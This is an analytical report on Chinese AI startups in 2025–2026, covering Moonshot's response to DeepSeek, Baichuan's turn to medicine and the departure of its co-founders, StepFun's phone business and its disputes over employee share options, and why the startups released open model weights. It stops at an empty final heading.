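People at Moonshot reacted to the news differently depending on their work. Hayley, who worked on user growth, went home to Wenzhou for Lunar New Year at the end of January, and all her friends and relatives asked if she had heard of DeepSeek. She told Liu it was the hardest New Year of her life. Kimi had been the app people talked about a year earlier, and her job had been to keep them talking about it.

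Moonshot usually holds its annual meeting in March, and employees can challenge management directly. In 2025 almost every question was about DeepSeek. Liu thought the sharpest came from the human resources team, which asked how to answer candidates who said, "DeepSeek also gave me an offer. Why should I join Kimi instead?"

Liu does not record an answer, and a good one would have been hard to find. In early 2024 Moonshot could point to its $1 billion funding round and a chatbot that was spreading quickly. A researcher choosing between the two companies in March 2025 could see that DeepSeek had the stronger model, a worldwide reputation and no outside investors to satisfy. Moonshot could still offer a small team and a chance to catch up, which appeals to some people but is more awkward to say in an interview.

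The algorithm team, which develops the models, was in a better mood. Alex, a member of the team, said that if he felt any strong emotion, it was excitement. Liu found that much of the team felt the same way because DeepSeek had succeeded through the kind of work they did. Kevin, an early member of the product team, was not especially worried either. He thought DeepSeek had become popular because of its model, and that a better model from Moonshot would give the product team more to build with.

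Moonshot's growth staff had the most to lose, since the company had just cut their budget. Phoebe, who was in her early twenties or a little older, had been buying advertisements. She felt a deep sense of crisis and decided to move into product and engineering, which meant learning much of the work from scratch. She streamed hundreds of hours of her studying on Bilibili. Moonshot let her change jobs without much hesitation.

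Phoebe's story reflects well on the company, but she is the only growth employee whose retraining Liu describes. Liu doesn't say how many others tried to change jobs, whether anyone left because they could not, or what Julian did after the holiday campaign she had been crying over became irrelevant.

"In a way, DeepSeek saved us," Alex told Liu about a year later, when Moonshot was thriving and it was easy to see the shock as a blessing. But in February 2025, Pandaily's source had already described DeepSeek's success as a significant motivation for Moonshot.

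DeepSeek presumably saved Moonshot from another year of bidding against ByteDance for advertising. Kimi was already far behind ByteDance's Doubao by the end of 2024, and continuing would probably have left Moonshot further behind with less money. A company that has told investors it is building a mass audience cannot easily stop trying, but DeepSeek's success gave the co-founders a reason that investors could understand.

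At least part of Moonshot's research plan did not come from DeepSeek. The company had presented a mathematical reasoning model in November 2024. In January 2025, Yang Zhilin began a conversation with a prospective employee by telling him, "Reinforcement learning is the future." Moonshot had also been working on K2, its main model of 2025, since late 2024, according to KrASIA's *China’s “AI tigers” return to the ring as the foundation model race*.

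KrASIA says DeepSeek beat Moonshot to a launch and that Moonshot then scrambled to release a transitional model, K1.5. This is hard to believe as stated, because K1.5 came out on the same day as R1 and a reasoning model can't be trained in a few hours. Moonshot may have hurried the announcement if it expected a release from DeepSeek. K1.5 could also work with images and was, by Moonshot's account, comparable to o1, but it attracted little attention. Moonshot had published a paper about K1.5 without releasing the weights, whereas anyone could download R1.

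Moonshot's researchers were already doing work similar to DeepSeek's when DeepSeek overtook them. Before R1, they had to share the company's money and its founders' attention with the campaign for more users. Afterwards, when Liu asked people at Moonshot what mattered most, almost all of them said the model.

### What Yan and Jiang thought had gone wrong

Yan Junjie of MiniMax had begun to say similar things before R1 appeared. In an interview that January, which KrASIA quotes in *Forget the price wars*, he said the Chinese AI industry had spent two years under a "massive misconception" that "more users equals faster model improvement". As a result, companies were spending enormous sums on user traffic.

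Yan was well placed to judge this because his company, MiniMax, had made the mistake he described and already had a large audience. Talkie alone reportedly had almost 30 million monthly users in December 2024, so MiniMax should have been among the first to notice if a large audience made models better.

His view has a good technical basis. Most of what people type into a character-chat app is of little use for teaching a model to solve an equation or repair a program, because users rarely know the correct answer and may prefer a pleasant reply to an accurate one. To train R1, DeepSeek needed problems with answers that a program could check and enough computing power for the model to attempt them many times, and ten million more users would have contributed very little to that.

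Yang had argued almost the opposite in February 2024, when he expected user data to eventually matter more than the base model. R1 weakened the case for paying to acquire millions of users in advance. Yang could still be right about the long run, because a company still has to learn from users which answers they find useful and where an assistant fails at office tasks.

Yan also said MiniMax needed to build a "technology brand", because technical progress drove the industry. He regretted not publishing the company's model weights from the start. On January 15, MiniMax (2025) had released the weights of MiniMax-01, its first open models. The language model had 456 billion parameters and used 45.9 billion of them for each token.

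MiniMax released the models about three weeks after DeepSeek's V3 and five days before R1, so R1 cannot have prompted the release. V3 may have affected the decision to publish the weights, which a company can make quite late, but MiniMax must have chosen the design much earlier. It replaced most of the model's standard attention, which needs roughly four times as much computation when a text doubles in length, with a version that needs only twice as much. Engineers cannot make such a change to a model this large, train it and write a 68-page paper about it in three weeks.

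Yan stood to gain from this argument because he was introducing new models and wanted developers to see MiniMax as more than the maker of a popular character-chat app. But the company later cut promotion, which matches what he said.

Speaking for StepFun in May 2025, Jiang Daxin said DeepSeek had shown that paying for traffic in the traditional way no longer worked for AI products. "We have no fear," he said, adding that the path to AGI was clearer than ever. *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments, Predicts Shift in C-End Traffic Investment* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports the conversation and refers to StepFun as StepAI.

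Jiang's evidence was a list of successes that included ChatGPT, DeepSeek, the animated film *Ne Zha* and the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. These show that a very good product can spread quickly by word of mouth, but the list leaves out good products that went unnoticed, an obvious example being K1.5 from the same winter. Jiang's view is also slightly at odds with StepFun's own advertising in February. He may have changed his mind in the meantime, or StepFun may have been spending too little for it to matter.

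Jiang and Yan disagreed somewhat about users. Jiang said that applications supply valuable data for improving models and that the two should develop together. He was particularly interested in phones and AI glasses, which could give a model data about the user's surroundings. Such data is more informative than more casual chats, so his position is compatible with Yan's if the aim is to find useful data rather than as many users as possible.

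He thought StepFun should keep training its own models, and said that breakthroughs in models had to come before commercial success. The company had already released 22 models. He promised a full-strength reasoning model called Step R1 within two to three months. StepFun released the reasoning model roughly on schedule, on July 25, but named it Step-3.

### Looking for other jobs in July 2025

The founders sounded confident in the spring, but many of their employees were open to leaving. By early July, about 41% of staff across the six AI tigers had marked themselves as "open to new opportunities", according to figures from the job platform Maimai cited in KrASIA's *China's "AI tigers" return to the ring*.

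People choose this status on their own profiles, so it does not mean that 41% had resigned, applied for another job or had an interview. KrASIA does not say how many profiles Maimai counted. Maimai's users are unlikely to be typical employees, because people who are thinking about moving have more reason to keep a profile on a job platform. Some may also choose the status only to see what they could earn elsewhere, since large companies were competing for AI specialists at the time.

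The figure also combines six companies in very different situations, so it reveals little about Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun individually. As a hypothetical example, if each company had the same number of profiles and 70% of people at Baichuan and 01.AI, the two that had retreated furthest, were open to offers, the average for the other four would be 26.5%. Without a figure from before DeepSeek's success, or one for ByteDance or Alibaba, it is also impossible to tell how unusual 41% was. KrASIA mentions employee departures and internal reorganisations in the same months, so there was unrest, but the Maimai figure cannot measure it.

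By the time KrASIA published its article, several of the companies were doing better. MiniMax had released new products on five consecutive days in June, including a reasoning model called M1 and a video model that became popular for its clips of diving cats. Moonshot released K2 in July, and on July 28 it was the sixth most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. This is a narrow measure, but those developers could easily have chosen another model, and Moonshot had not used advertisements to attract them.

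The new emphasis on models created new deadlines. Zhipu, which had by then renamed itself Z.ai, learned the technical details of K2 only when Moonshot released it, and sped up the last month of training for its own GLM-4.5. One employee said everyone on the algorithm team was "glued to" the latest release from Alibaba's Qwen, afraid that a large gap would make the company a laughing stock. At Moonshot in December, the growth staff had been the ones working to deadlines, but the pressure now fell more directly on the people who trained the models. KrASIA observes that funding increasingly depended on their results.

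Baichuan and 01.AI had no comparable releases that summer and were absent from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where the others competed for attention. 01.AI had already moved away from training large models, and several of its employees had left for Alibaba's cloud division. Baichuan had laid off its financial services team in March to focus on medicine.

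## Layoffs at Baichuan and StepFun's turn to phones and cars, 2025–2026

Baichuan laid off staff in the spring of 2025 as it stopped training general-purpose models. StepFun kept training them, but its own apps had attracted few users, and it came to rely on other companies' phones and cars to reach people. StepFun also lost employees in 2025, though less visibly, and some of them took it to court in 2026.

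### Baichuan's first two years

Wang Xiaochuan started Baichuan to build a Chinese OpenAI, and DoNews reported in April 2023 that he expected to release "China's best large model" within the year. 达摩财经's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026) cites one of his slogans from that period, that Baichuan was one step behind OpenAI in its ideals and three steps ahead in practical use.

Baichuan then changed its target customers several times. After its first open-weight models, it released a model in October 2023 that could take in 350,000 Chinese characters at once, well above Kimi's limit at the time, and used it to enter the corporate market. In December it released a set of API models that companies could customise. It turned to consumers in May 2024 with Baixiaoying, but five months later it introduced a package to help businesses install and run large models.

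Baichuan's sales to businesses seem to have been going quite well. A former employee told TMTPost that the company earned more than 100 million yuan from its API in 2024, with finance among its strongest markets. MiniMax earned about 62 million yuan from its API and other business services that year. The employee also said Baichuan's revenue was far above that of Zhipu and the other model companies, which is harder to believe because MiniMax earned more than 200 million yuan from all its products. Baichuan has not published accounts that would settle the matter, and the employee conceded that the API income fell far short of the cost of training.

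Baichuan completed a 5 billion yuan funding round in July 2024 at a valuation of about 20 billion yuan. But several former employees said people inside the company were already arguing that year about whether to continue with general-purpose models.

### The dismissals of March 2025

On March 3, 2025, Baichuan dismissed the team that sold its models to financial companies, and the employees signed termination agreements the same day. Baichuan said it wanted to concentrate on medicine, so they lost their jobs because of a change in strategy, regardless of their results. If the former employee's account of 2024 is right, they had worked in one of the few parts of the company that brought in substantial revenue.

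Five days later, DoNews carried a report from unnamed sources that Baichuan was giving up selling to businesses and had stopped training new general-purpose models. Other reports that month said Baichuan might cut about a hundred jobs.

Wang did not give his reasons in writing until April 10, the company's second anniversary and more than five weeks after the finance team had left. In his letter, he admitted that Baichuan had spread itself too thin. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) reports that he planned to focus the company's models on helping doctors and researchers with diagnosis and treatment, and on advancing clinical medicine and epidemiology.

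Baichuan's later releases supported the anonymous report about training, as every major model it released in the following year was medical. The number of job losses is less certain. TMTPost says a reorganisation that began in April 2025 reduced the staff to no more than 300 and removed layers of management, leaving a little over ten people reporting directly to Wang. If a hundred people were dismissed and 300 stayed, Baichuan cut a quarter of its workforce, but some of those who left had resigned, and there is no reliable count of dismissals or resignations.

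A flatter company helps the remaining employees in some ways, since they no longer need three managers to approve an idea. It also lets the founder make more of the decisions, and Wang had just used that power firmly.

### Wang and his co-founders

TMTPost reported in July 2026 that almost all of Baichuan's co-founders opposed the turn to medicine and argued fiercely with Wang over whether the company could and should keep competing in general-purpose models. The co-founders believed the company had a good future in such models. "No one could talk Wang Xiaochuan round," said a person close to him, who added that Wang trusted his own judgment more. The article's sources are all anonymous. 达摩财经 gave the same account five days later in very similar words, so its report is probably not independent confirmation.

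TMTPost says Wang prevailed because he had a veto as chief executive. A veto normally lets someone block a decision, not impose a new strategy, but in this case it may have been enough. A general-purpose model soon falls behind its competitors unless the company pays to train the next one, so Wang could end the work by refusing to approve that spending, even if every co-founder wanted to continue.

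The co-founders also had a financial reason to object. The person close to Wang said Baichuan had been one of the first Chinese model companies to prepare for a stock-market listing and expected to list in 2025 or 2026, perhaps before any of the others. A listing would have raised money when private investors were reluctant to pay higher prices, and would eventually have let founders and employees sell shares. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026, while Baichuan was planning a 2027 listing.

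By the summer of 2026 Wang was the only founder left. Hong Tao, who had built the commercial team, left in December 2024. Jiao Ke and Chen Weipeng, the head of model research, both left in March 2025 and started their own AI companies. Jiao's company makes Laifu, a personalised AI radio app. Xie Jian, a technical co-founder, left in July 2025. The last to leave was Ru Liyun, Wang's fellow student at Tsinghua and a former chief operating officer at Sogou. 中金在线's *慧辰股份双线发力AI赛道* (2026) confirms that he became president of Huichen, a listed company, where he runs its work on AI applications and computing.

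达摩财经 attributes these departures to Wang forcing his plan through, which explains some of them better than others. Hong left four months before the letter and cited personal reasons, according to AI Proem's *Four Tigers' Fate Divides, Big Tech Rejoices, Manus Moves to Singapore* (2025), although he may well have lost the argument already under way. People who could raise money for their own AI companies in 2025 had a good reason to leave in any case. Ru disagreed with Wang about what Baichuan should work on but stayed for more than a year.

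Ru had wanted Baichuan to focus on models for writing software. In early 2025 he publicly praised Anthropic, whose Claude models were becoming popular with programmers, and argued that a startup with a strong research team could still stand out in coding. Zhipu made a similar bet, and its share price rose enormously. Wang has since said that Claude succeeded in coding and credited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a deep understanding of the technology.

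Ru was right about the market, but Baichuan might not have won a share of it. Programming tools depend heavily on the quality of the underlying model, and Baichuan would have had to compete with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot to build a better one. Still, it stopped trying shortly before it became obvious that programming was the most profitable use for such models, and some former employees now describe Wang as too conservative.

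### The medical models and Baichuan's cash

Baichuan released its first model under the new plan, Baichuan-M2, on August 10, 2025, after several quiet months. Hospitals are reluctant to send patient records to outside servers, so Baichuan designed M2 to run on hospitals' own equipment. It published the weights and said the compressed model fitted on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for computer games. *China's Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model That Outperforms OpenAI* (zhangxinyue, 2025) puts the cost of deployment at about $1,400, 1/57 of the cost of running DeepSeek's R1 on two servers.

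That article's title slightly overstates M2's result. M2 scored 60.1 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, against 57.6 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI had more capable models whose weights it had not released. The score is still impressive for a model that runs on one gaming graphics card, and it shows why medicine appealed to a company that no longer wanted to compete on model size.

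M3 followed in January 2026, with open weights and more emphasis on asking patients questions before offering an opinion. Nine days later, Baichuan released M3 Plus, which tied its statements to medical evidence. The company gave institutions serving medical workers free API access to M3 Plus. In May, it released M4, which can remember a patient's history over a long course of treatment, and Baixiaoyi, an AI family doctor app for home use.

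Baichuan reported a hallucination rate (the share of statements that are false or invented) of 2.6% for M3 Plus and, according to DoNews, 3.3% for M4. M4 may have faced a harder test, but a company selling medical advice needs to explain the increase.

Around the time of M3, Baichuan said it had about 3 billion yuan in cash. It had raised between 5.4 billion and 7.5 billion yuan, depending on whether the 5 billion yuan round of July 2024 included the $300 million announced the previous October. Assuming it had raised no more since, it still had roughly 40% to 55% of its investors' money almost three years after it started. If the company's figure is even approximately right, Baichuan was in no danger of closing soon.

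But investors had become more careful. In August 2025 Baichuan was preparing to raise money at a valuation of $2.75 billion, roughly the same as its 20 billion yuan valuation a year earlier. By July 2026 TMTPost put Moonshot's valuation at $30 billion.

Baichuan also had to replace the income it had given up. According to 达摩财经, Wang hopes three groups will pay. Patients could buy services after Baixiaoyi helps them decide what to do about a problem, drug companies could pay for an AI service that helps patients take their medicines properly, and hospitals could pay for help attracting patients and bringing them back for follow-up visits. The article does not report significant revenue from any of them. Baichuan also competes in online health care with Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan, and with Chunyu Doctor, which can arrange visits to real doctors.

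Wang dismisses the competition from Ant Group's health app, Afu, saying that it relies on access to many users, while Baichuan's product has to satisfy medical experts as well as patients. 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026) reports that Baichuan is testing a cancer model with the National Cancer Center and the hospital of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, and an AI paediatrician with Beijing Children's Hospital, both in real clinical settings. These partners are helping to develop and test the products but have not necessarily agreed to buy them.

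ITBear's *王小川引入新合伙人* (2026), citing unnamed people in the industry, reports that Wang brought in Dong Lu in September 2026 as a partner responsible for marketing and fundraising. The two had worked together at Sogou for almost seven years. The appointment suggests that Baichuan was looking for investors again, or preparing to, and that Wang preferred to do so with someone he already trusted.

### Why Wang gave up general-purpose models

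In April 2025, Bloomberg Law described the change as a shift to survive in a market DeepSeek had transformed. In July, AI Proem asked whether it was the "beginning of the end" for Baichuan as a serious language-model company. Wang sees it as a choice. He told reporters in May 2026 that competing on general models would have been another option, but that even a glamorous listing would not have made him any less anxious. TMTPost suspects he said this to console himself.

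He had a long-standing interest in medicine, which suggests that his focus on it in 2025 was not just an excuse. When he started Baichuan, he said he wanted to contribute to life science and medicine over the next twenty years. He had earlier invested in Xiaolu, a Chinese-medicine business that Alibaba's health company later bought, and was involved in DeepCare, a dental AI company.

But Wang had spent two years on many other things. He had built a finance sales team and a consumer chatbot and promised to make the best general model in China, none of which he would have needed if medicine had been his only real aim. In May 2026 he said his biggest mistake had been running so many lines of work at once, because a young company could hardly sustain them. This supports the view that he cut back under pressure and kept the part he cared about most.

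The pressure came mainly from doubts about whether further spending would pay off. TMTPost cites an estimate by Elon Musk that OpenAI would need 30,000 to 50,000 H100 chips to train GPT-5, costing more than $700 million, or about as much as Baichuan's entire 5 billion yuan round. This overstates the cost of a single model because the chips can be reused, and DeepSeek had trained V3 for far less. But lower costs do not remove the risk, described by a person who worked on pretraining at a large Chinese company, that a startup could spend heavily to match the best existing model, only for a richer company to give away one just as good.

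DeepSeek did more or less that in the winter before Wang's letter. Moonshot concluded that it needed a better model, while Wang decided he should stop. Baichuan still had about 3 billion yuan in the bank nine months later, so it probably could have paid for another attempt. Wang thought the money would be wasted, but his co-founders disagreed.

Wang may find it difficult to keep Baichuan focused on medicine. In July 2026, TMTPost, citing the outlet 读佳, reported that the company was testing Nia Teams, a workplace tool for collaboration between people and AI. The tool may remain a small experiment, but it has little obvious connection to medicine, and Baichuan had dismissed its finance team only sixteen months earlier because the company was doing too much.

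### StepFun's apps and its phone customers

StepFun's early employees worked in a WeWork shared office to save money and discussed their plans around a tablet. Huxiu's *阶跃星辰：一家AI公司找答案的三年* (2026) describes the company's plan in its first years under Jiang Daxin as almost academically clear. Many of the engineers who joined from Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese image-recognition company, believed better technology would win.

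Neither of StepFun's two main consumer products, Maopaoya and the chatbot Yuewen, attracted many users or kept enough of them. Huxiu reports that Maopaoya has closed and that StepFun's remaining general app has about 506,000 monthly users, ranking 33rd among Chinese AI apps. Doubao had 345 million in the spring of 2026.

StepFun had meanwhile been supplying models to phone makers, a business that grew much larger and suited Jiang's interest in devices. In July 2025 StepFun shared a stand with the carmaker Geely at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. In December it released Step-GUI, a set of models that operate phone apps through the screen, as a person would. Earlier that month it had published a smaller model of this kind, which has 4 billion parameters and can run on the phone itself.

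StepFun had sound commercial reasons for turning to phones and cars. An API customer can easily switch to a cheaper model, but a phone maker that has built a model into its operating system has to test everything again before changing supplier. DoNews also expects income from devices to be steadier than income from chatbot users. And the phone maker had already paid to find the customers, so StepFun did not have to.

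StepFun said that by early 2026 its models were on more than 42 million phones from brands including OPPO, Honor and ZTE. That figure counts installations, and many owners may never have opened the features that use the models. DoNews reports nearly 20 million uses a day, which is less than one for every two phones. China AI Dispatch's *The Fork* reports a similar number as 20 million daily users of StepFun's software in cars, probably by mistake.

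StepFun earned little per device. Its 2025 revenue was about 500 million yuan, or about 12 yuan for each of those 42 million phones, and some of that revenue came from elsewhere. But its sales through device makers may be growing quickly. DoNews reports that use of StepFun's API for AI agents on devices grew for three quarters in a row up to the end of 2025, by almost 170% in total.

One weakness of the arrangement, China AI Dispatch points out, is that the hardware companies own the relationship with the customer. These companies meet ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent whenever they design a new phone, so StepFun has to keep its models good enough to justify choosing a much smaller supplier.

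### Yin Qi becomes chairman

On January 26, 2026, StepFun announced that Yin Qi had become its chairman and that it had raised more than 5 billion yuan. Yin co-founded Megvii and also chaired Qianli Technology, which develops car technology and works with StepFun. According to Huxiu, he had helped plan StepFun's strategy from the beginning, and most of its core algorithm team also came from Megvii.

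According to Huxiu, Jiang continued to run research and daily operations while Yin took charge of overall strategy, fundraising and device sales. 凤凰网's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) reports that Yin was also to set the company's technical direction, which would mean Jiang gave up some technical authority as well as the commercial side. Jiang, Yin, chief scientist Zhang Xiangyu and chief technology officer Zhu Yibo formed the core management team.

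StepFun did much of its work on phones and cars before January 2026, when Yin was appointed, so Huxiu's contrast between Jiang's years of technology and Yin's year of business is too simple. DoNews reports that by late December 2025, a month before the appointment, StepFun had hired Qi Junyuan, who used to run the desktop version of ByteDance's Doubao, for its phone business. Yin may have influenced that decision before he was appointed, but Jiang was already talking about devices the previous spring. It is less clear which of them decided to drop the consumer apps.

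Yin's appointment coincided with a large increase in StepFun's funding. The company raised a round in December 2024 from investors including Tencent and a Shanghai state fund, then completed no others for about thirteen months. It closed another round in January 2026 and raised nearly $2.5 billion more in May, for a total of over 20 billion yuan in less than half a year.

Several of the new investors were in the phone business. Huaqin and Longcheer design and manufacture phones for other brands, OmniVision makes camera sensors, and ZTE sells phones that use StepFun's models. Such investors can help StepFun get its models into more products, but those that are also customers may not want it to raise its prices.

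### A phone of its own

StepFun introduced its STEPX device brand in July 2026, along with its first phone, the Step AOS operating system and a personal agent called Amoo. The phone went on sale in October for 3,999 yuan (about $590).

As a supplier, StepFun had to agree with each phone maker on what its model could do and which apps it could use. The owner of an Honor or OPPO phone might use the model every day without hearing of StepFun. With its own phone, StepFun could design the model, operating system and hardware together, but it also had to pay for developing, selling and repairing the hardware while still training new models. Huxiu thinks whether this was sensible will depend on sales and profit margins.

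StepFun now also sells a phone that competes with those of OPPO, Honor and ZTE, which buy its models. They may not mind while STEPX is tiny, but if it succeeds they will have good reason to try another supplier, and StepFun could lose access to far more people than it gains through its own phone.

Unlike Baichuan, StepFun still develops general-purpose models. On December 1, 2026, it released Step 5, a model with about 600 billion parameters meant for programming and professional work, according to 每日经济新闻's *反思“窄而深”* (2026). StepFun's employees lost some of their products in the commercial change, but many of its researchers could continue the kind of work they had joined to do.

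### The people who left StepFun

Some employees left StepFun involuntarily in 2025, but there is no reliable figure for how many. Caixin reported in December 2026 that former employees in a dispute over their share options had mostly left during the company's difficult year, some voluntarily and some not. Its Chinese term for the second group, "passive departure", usually means that the employer dismissed someone or pushed them to leave.

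Huxiu describes a series of changes at StepFun, first from consumer apps to AI agents and then to devices. Each time, the company merged teams and changed reporting lines, and people left. Some employees who joined in 2023 because they believed in Jiang are still there. At Baichuan, a whole team lost its jobs on a known day. A reorganisation like StepFun's can be harder for an employee to interpret, because a new manager and a different project may be the only warning that a job has no future.

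The dispute is over stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a fixed price and become valuable if the company does. StepFun had agreed to buy back the options of employees who left, but Caixin reports that it did not do so at the agreed time. In April 2026, StepFun replaced its ownership structure, in which an overseas holding company controlled the Chinese business, so that a Chinese company could apply directly to list in Hong Kong. The former employees' options belonged to the old structure, and the business had become much more valuable in the meantime.

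StepFun notified at least 30 people that it wanted to buy back their options, according to Huxiu. It first offered 49 yuan (about $7) per option and later raised this to $10, but the two sides could not agree and went to court. Caixin says the company has set aside nearly 100 million yuan. Split equally among 30 people, that would be about 3.3 million yuan each, but more people may have a claim and the amounts are unlikely to be equal.

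According to a DoNews bulletin, at least ten people are suing, and courts in Shanghai have already rejected some of the claims. DoNews labels the bulletin as written by an AI model, so it is weak evidence. Huxiu reported in late November that the case was still going on.

Former employees who want today's price for options from a bad year are asking to share in a recovery that came after they left. Some of them did not choose to leave, though, and there would have been much less to argue about if StepFun had paid on time. The delay may have saved cash when the company had little coming in, but people who had just lost their income had to wait for their money.

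### The interrupted listing

StepFun's plans to list in Hong Kong became public in February 2026, when DoNews reported that it was considering an offering to raise about $500 million. 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that StepFun could apply as early as June 8 and that leading investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion. The article puts StepFun's expected 2026 revenue at about 1.2 billion yuan, more than twice the 2025 figure.

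On December 4, three days after the release of Step 5, Reuters reported that StepFun had suspended its plan to list. According to 鉅亨網's *上海書記落馬震盪AI圈* (2026), which summarises the report, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, had fallen from office in an anti-corruption investigation, and regulators were looking more closely at technology investments he had supported. Infinigence, another Chinese AI startup, had also halted its listing.

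StepFun is based in Shanghai and took money from the city's state investment company in 2024, which may be why the investigation affected it. The money it raised earlier in 2026 should let it wait some time for a listing. Employees who were counting on the listing to turn their options into cash will also have to wait.

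## Why the startups began releasing model weights

By the end of 2026, all four startups had published weights for models that were expensive to train. Before 2025, only Baichuan had done this with a general-purpose language model. Open release meant giving away their main product, but it brought in users, computing power and engineering help that the startups, which depended on investors' money, would otherwise have had to pay for.

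### What each company opened, and when

Baichuan began releasing model weights in June 2023, two months after its founding, when it had little else to show. Its first model had 7 billion parameters. It released a 13-billion-parameter model in July and improved versions of both, called Baichuan 2, in September. These models were useful to Chinese developers because Meta's Llama, then the best-known open-weight model, was weak in Chinese. Baichuan kept its larger models, from a 53-billion-parameter model in August 2023 to Baichuan 4 in May 2024, for its own apps and API customers. It resumed releasing weights in January 2025 with a small medical model, Baichuan-M1, and later released the weights of M2 and M3.

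MiniMax kept its models closed until it released MiniMax-01 in January 2025. In June it released M1, a reasoning model built on MiniMax-01, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. M2 followed in October under the similarly permissive MIT licence. MiniMax kept its video generators closed for longer. 钛媒体's *MiniMax，拼命游过斩杀线* describes H3, released on July 31, 2026, as the company's first open model for generating media. It also says MiniMax has now joined the open-source camp, although the company had been releasing open language models for about eighteen months by then. Its most recent open language model came out on October 23, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

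StepFun did not release the weights of Step-1 or Step-2. It released the weights of a video generator and a speech model in February 2025, about four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and those of Step-3 that July.

Moonshot published a few small models in early 2025 and then K2, with a trillion parameters, on July 11. K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, which made it the largest open-weight model in the world, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. An improved version, K3.1 Pro, followed in the autumn. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on November 5.

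R1 may have hurried StepFun and Moonshot, but MiniMax and Baichuan had opened models before it came out. Interconnected, a technology blog, says instead that Moonshot decided to open its later models because its closed first-generation model did so badly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Kimi's popularity in China in early 2024, but it fits the weak reception of K1.5 and the fact that hardly anyone abroad had heard of Moonshot.

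### What K2 took from DeepSeek

Moonshot's engineers discussed K2's design on Zhihu, and ChinaTalk translated several of their posts. K2, like DeepSeek's V3, is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of each layer into small networks called experts and uses a router to pick a few of them for each token. Adding experts lets the model store more without adding much computation per token.

DeepSeek's V3 routes each token to eight of 256 experts, or one in 32. Moonshot raised the total to 384 and still used eight, or one in 48. Su Jianlin, a Moonshot engineer, wrote that the team had spent a long time experimenting with one in eight and tried smaller fractions only after solving some infrastructure problems. He said the gains were large and that it felt like fulfilling a prophecy DeepSeek had already made.

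K2 also uses V3's attention mechanism, with the same memory-saving compression as DeepSeek-V2. Moonshot reduced the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate tokens to one another, to make up for the extra experts. Another engineer, Liu Shaowei, said Moonshot had tested many other designs before training K2 and none clearly beat V3's. K2 was already going to be much larger than V3 and trained with Muon, a newer method of adjusting the weights, so the team did not want to add another untested element just to be original.

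This was a sensible decision for a company with limited money. A design that works in a small experiment can fail in a large one, and a failed training run for a trillion-parameter model wastes weeks of rented chip time. DeepSeek had already paid to test its design at scale, found that it worked, and published the details.

But Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's design is a better explanation of how it built K2 than of why it released the weights, since it could have used the design and kept the model private. A sense of obligation may have played some part. Su said Moonshot chose the attention mechanism partly as a tribute to DeepSeek, because K2 was Moonshot's first large open model.

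### What a free model saves its maker

Justin Wong, also an engineer at Moonshot, first explained the K2 release as a way to get publicity, writing that the company obviously wanted recognition and that a closed K2 would have received much less attention. Moonshot had been the biggest advertiser among Chinese AI companies in 2024, according to ChinaTalk, citing AppGrowing. Unlike people who see a chatbot advertisement and may try the product once, programmers who get a free model test it, write about their results and sometimes build it into a product that other people use.

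By July 2026, open-weight Chinese models, including one from MiniMax, held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. They were also cheap, so openness doesn't fully explain their popularity. Moonshot dislikes advertising, but Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, mentions an allegation on the social network X that someone had paid influencers to promote that model. If the allegation is true, some of the model's publicity was not free.

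Moonshot struggled to run its popular models alone. After it released K2.5 in early 2026, it had to tighten limits on how many tokens customers could use per minute, and some businesses offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in advance for priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Interconnected reports that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out.

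Open weights let other companies supply chips that the startups lack. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an analysis on 华尔街见闻 by the technology news service of Tencent, a Moonshot investor, distinguishes resellers from hosts. A reseller passes each request on to Moonshot for processing, while a host runs the downloaded weights on its own machines and pays for the computing itself. More than ten companies offered K3 within weeks, and several of them, including Together AI, Modal and DigitalOcean, were hosts. Hosts can also serve customers who do not want to send confidential data to a company in China.

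K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 20 chips, or in practice three eight-chip servers. At $2 per chip-hour, those servers cost about $35,000 a month whether or not anyone uses them. Few companies have enough work for K3 to justify that expense, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run it on their own infrastructure. Most people who want K3 therefore still buy tokens from a provider, even though the model is free.

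Releasing weights also lets outside developers do engineering work for the maker. Wong wrote that within 24 hours of K2's release, volunteers had adapted it to run on Apple computers and made a compressed version, work that Moonshot did not have the staff to do. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model, and that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model, Inkling. Such projects show what Kimi can do, but much of the income from them goes to other companies.

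Wong also argued that openness forces a company to be honest. Anyone with the weights can repeat a test, so the company cannot rely on tricks hidden in its own app to make a model look better. This probably puts useful pressure on researchers, although a company can still train a model to do well on well-known tests.

The effect on recruitment is harder to measure. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in his July 2024 interview that publishing earns a company respect and helps it attract talented people. Moonshot's recruiters saw this effect in March 2025, when candidates compared its offers with DeepSeek's. After K2's release, candidates could examine Moonshot's best work before an interview and read why its engineers built it that way. That must have helped, but nobody has published figures on how many people joined because of it.

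### How a host can undercut the maker

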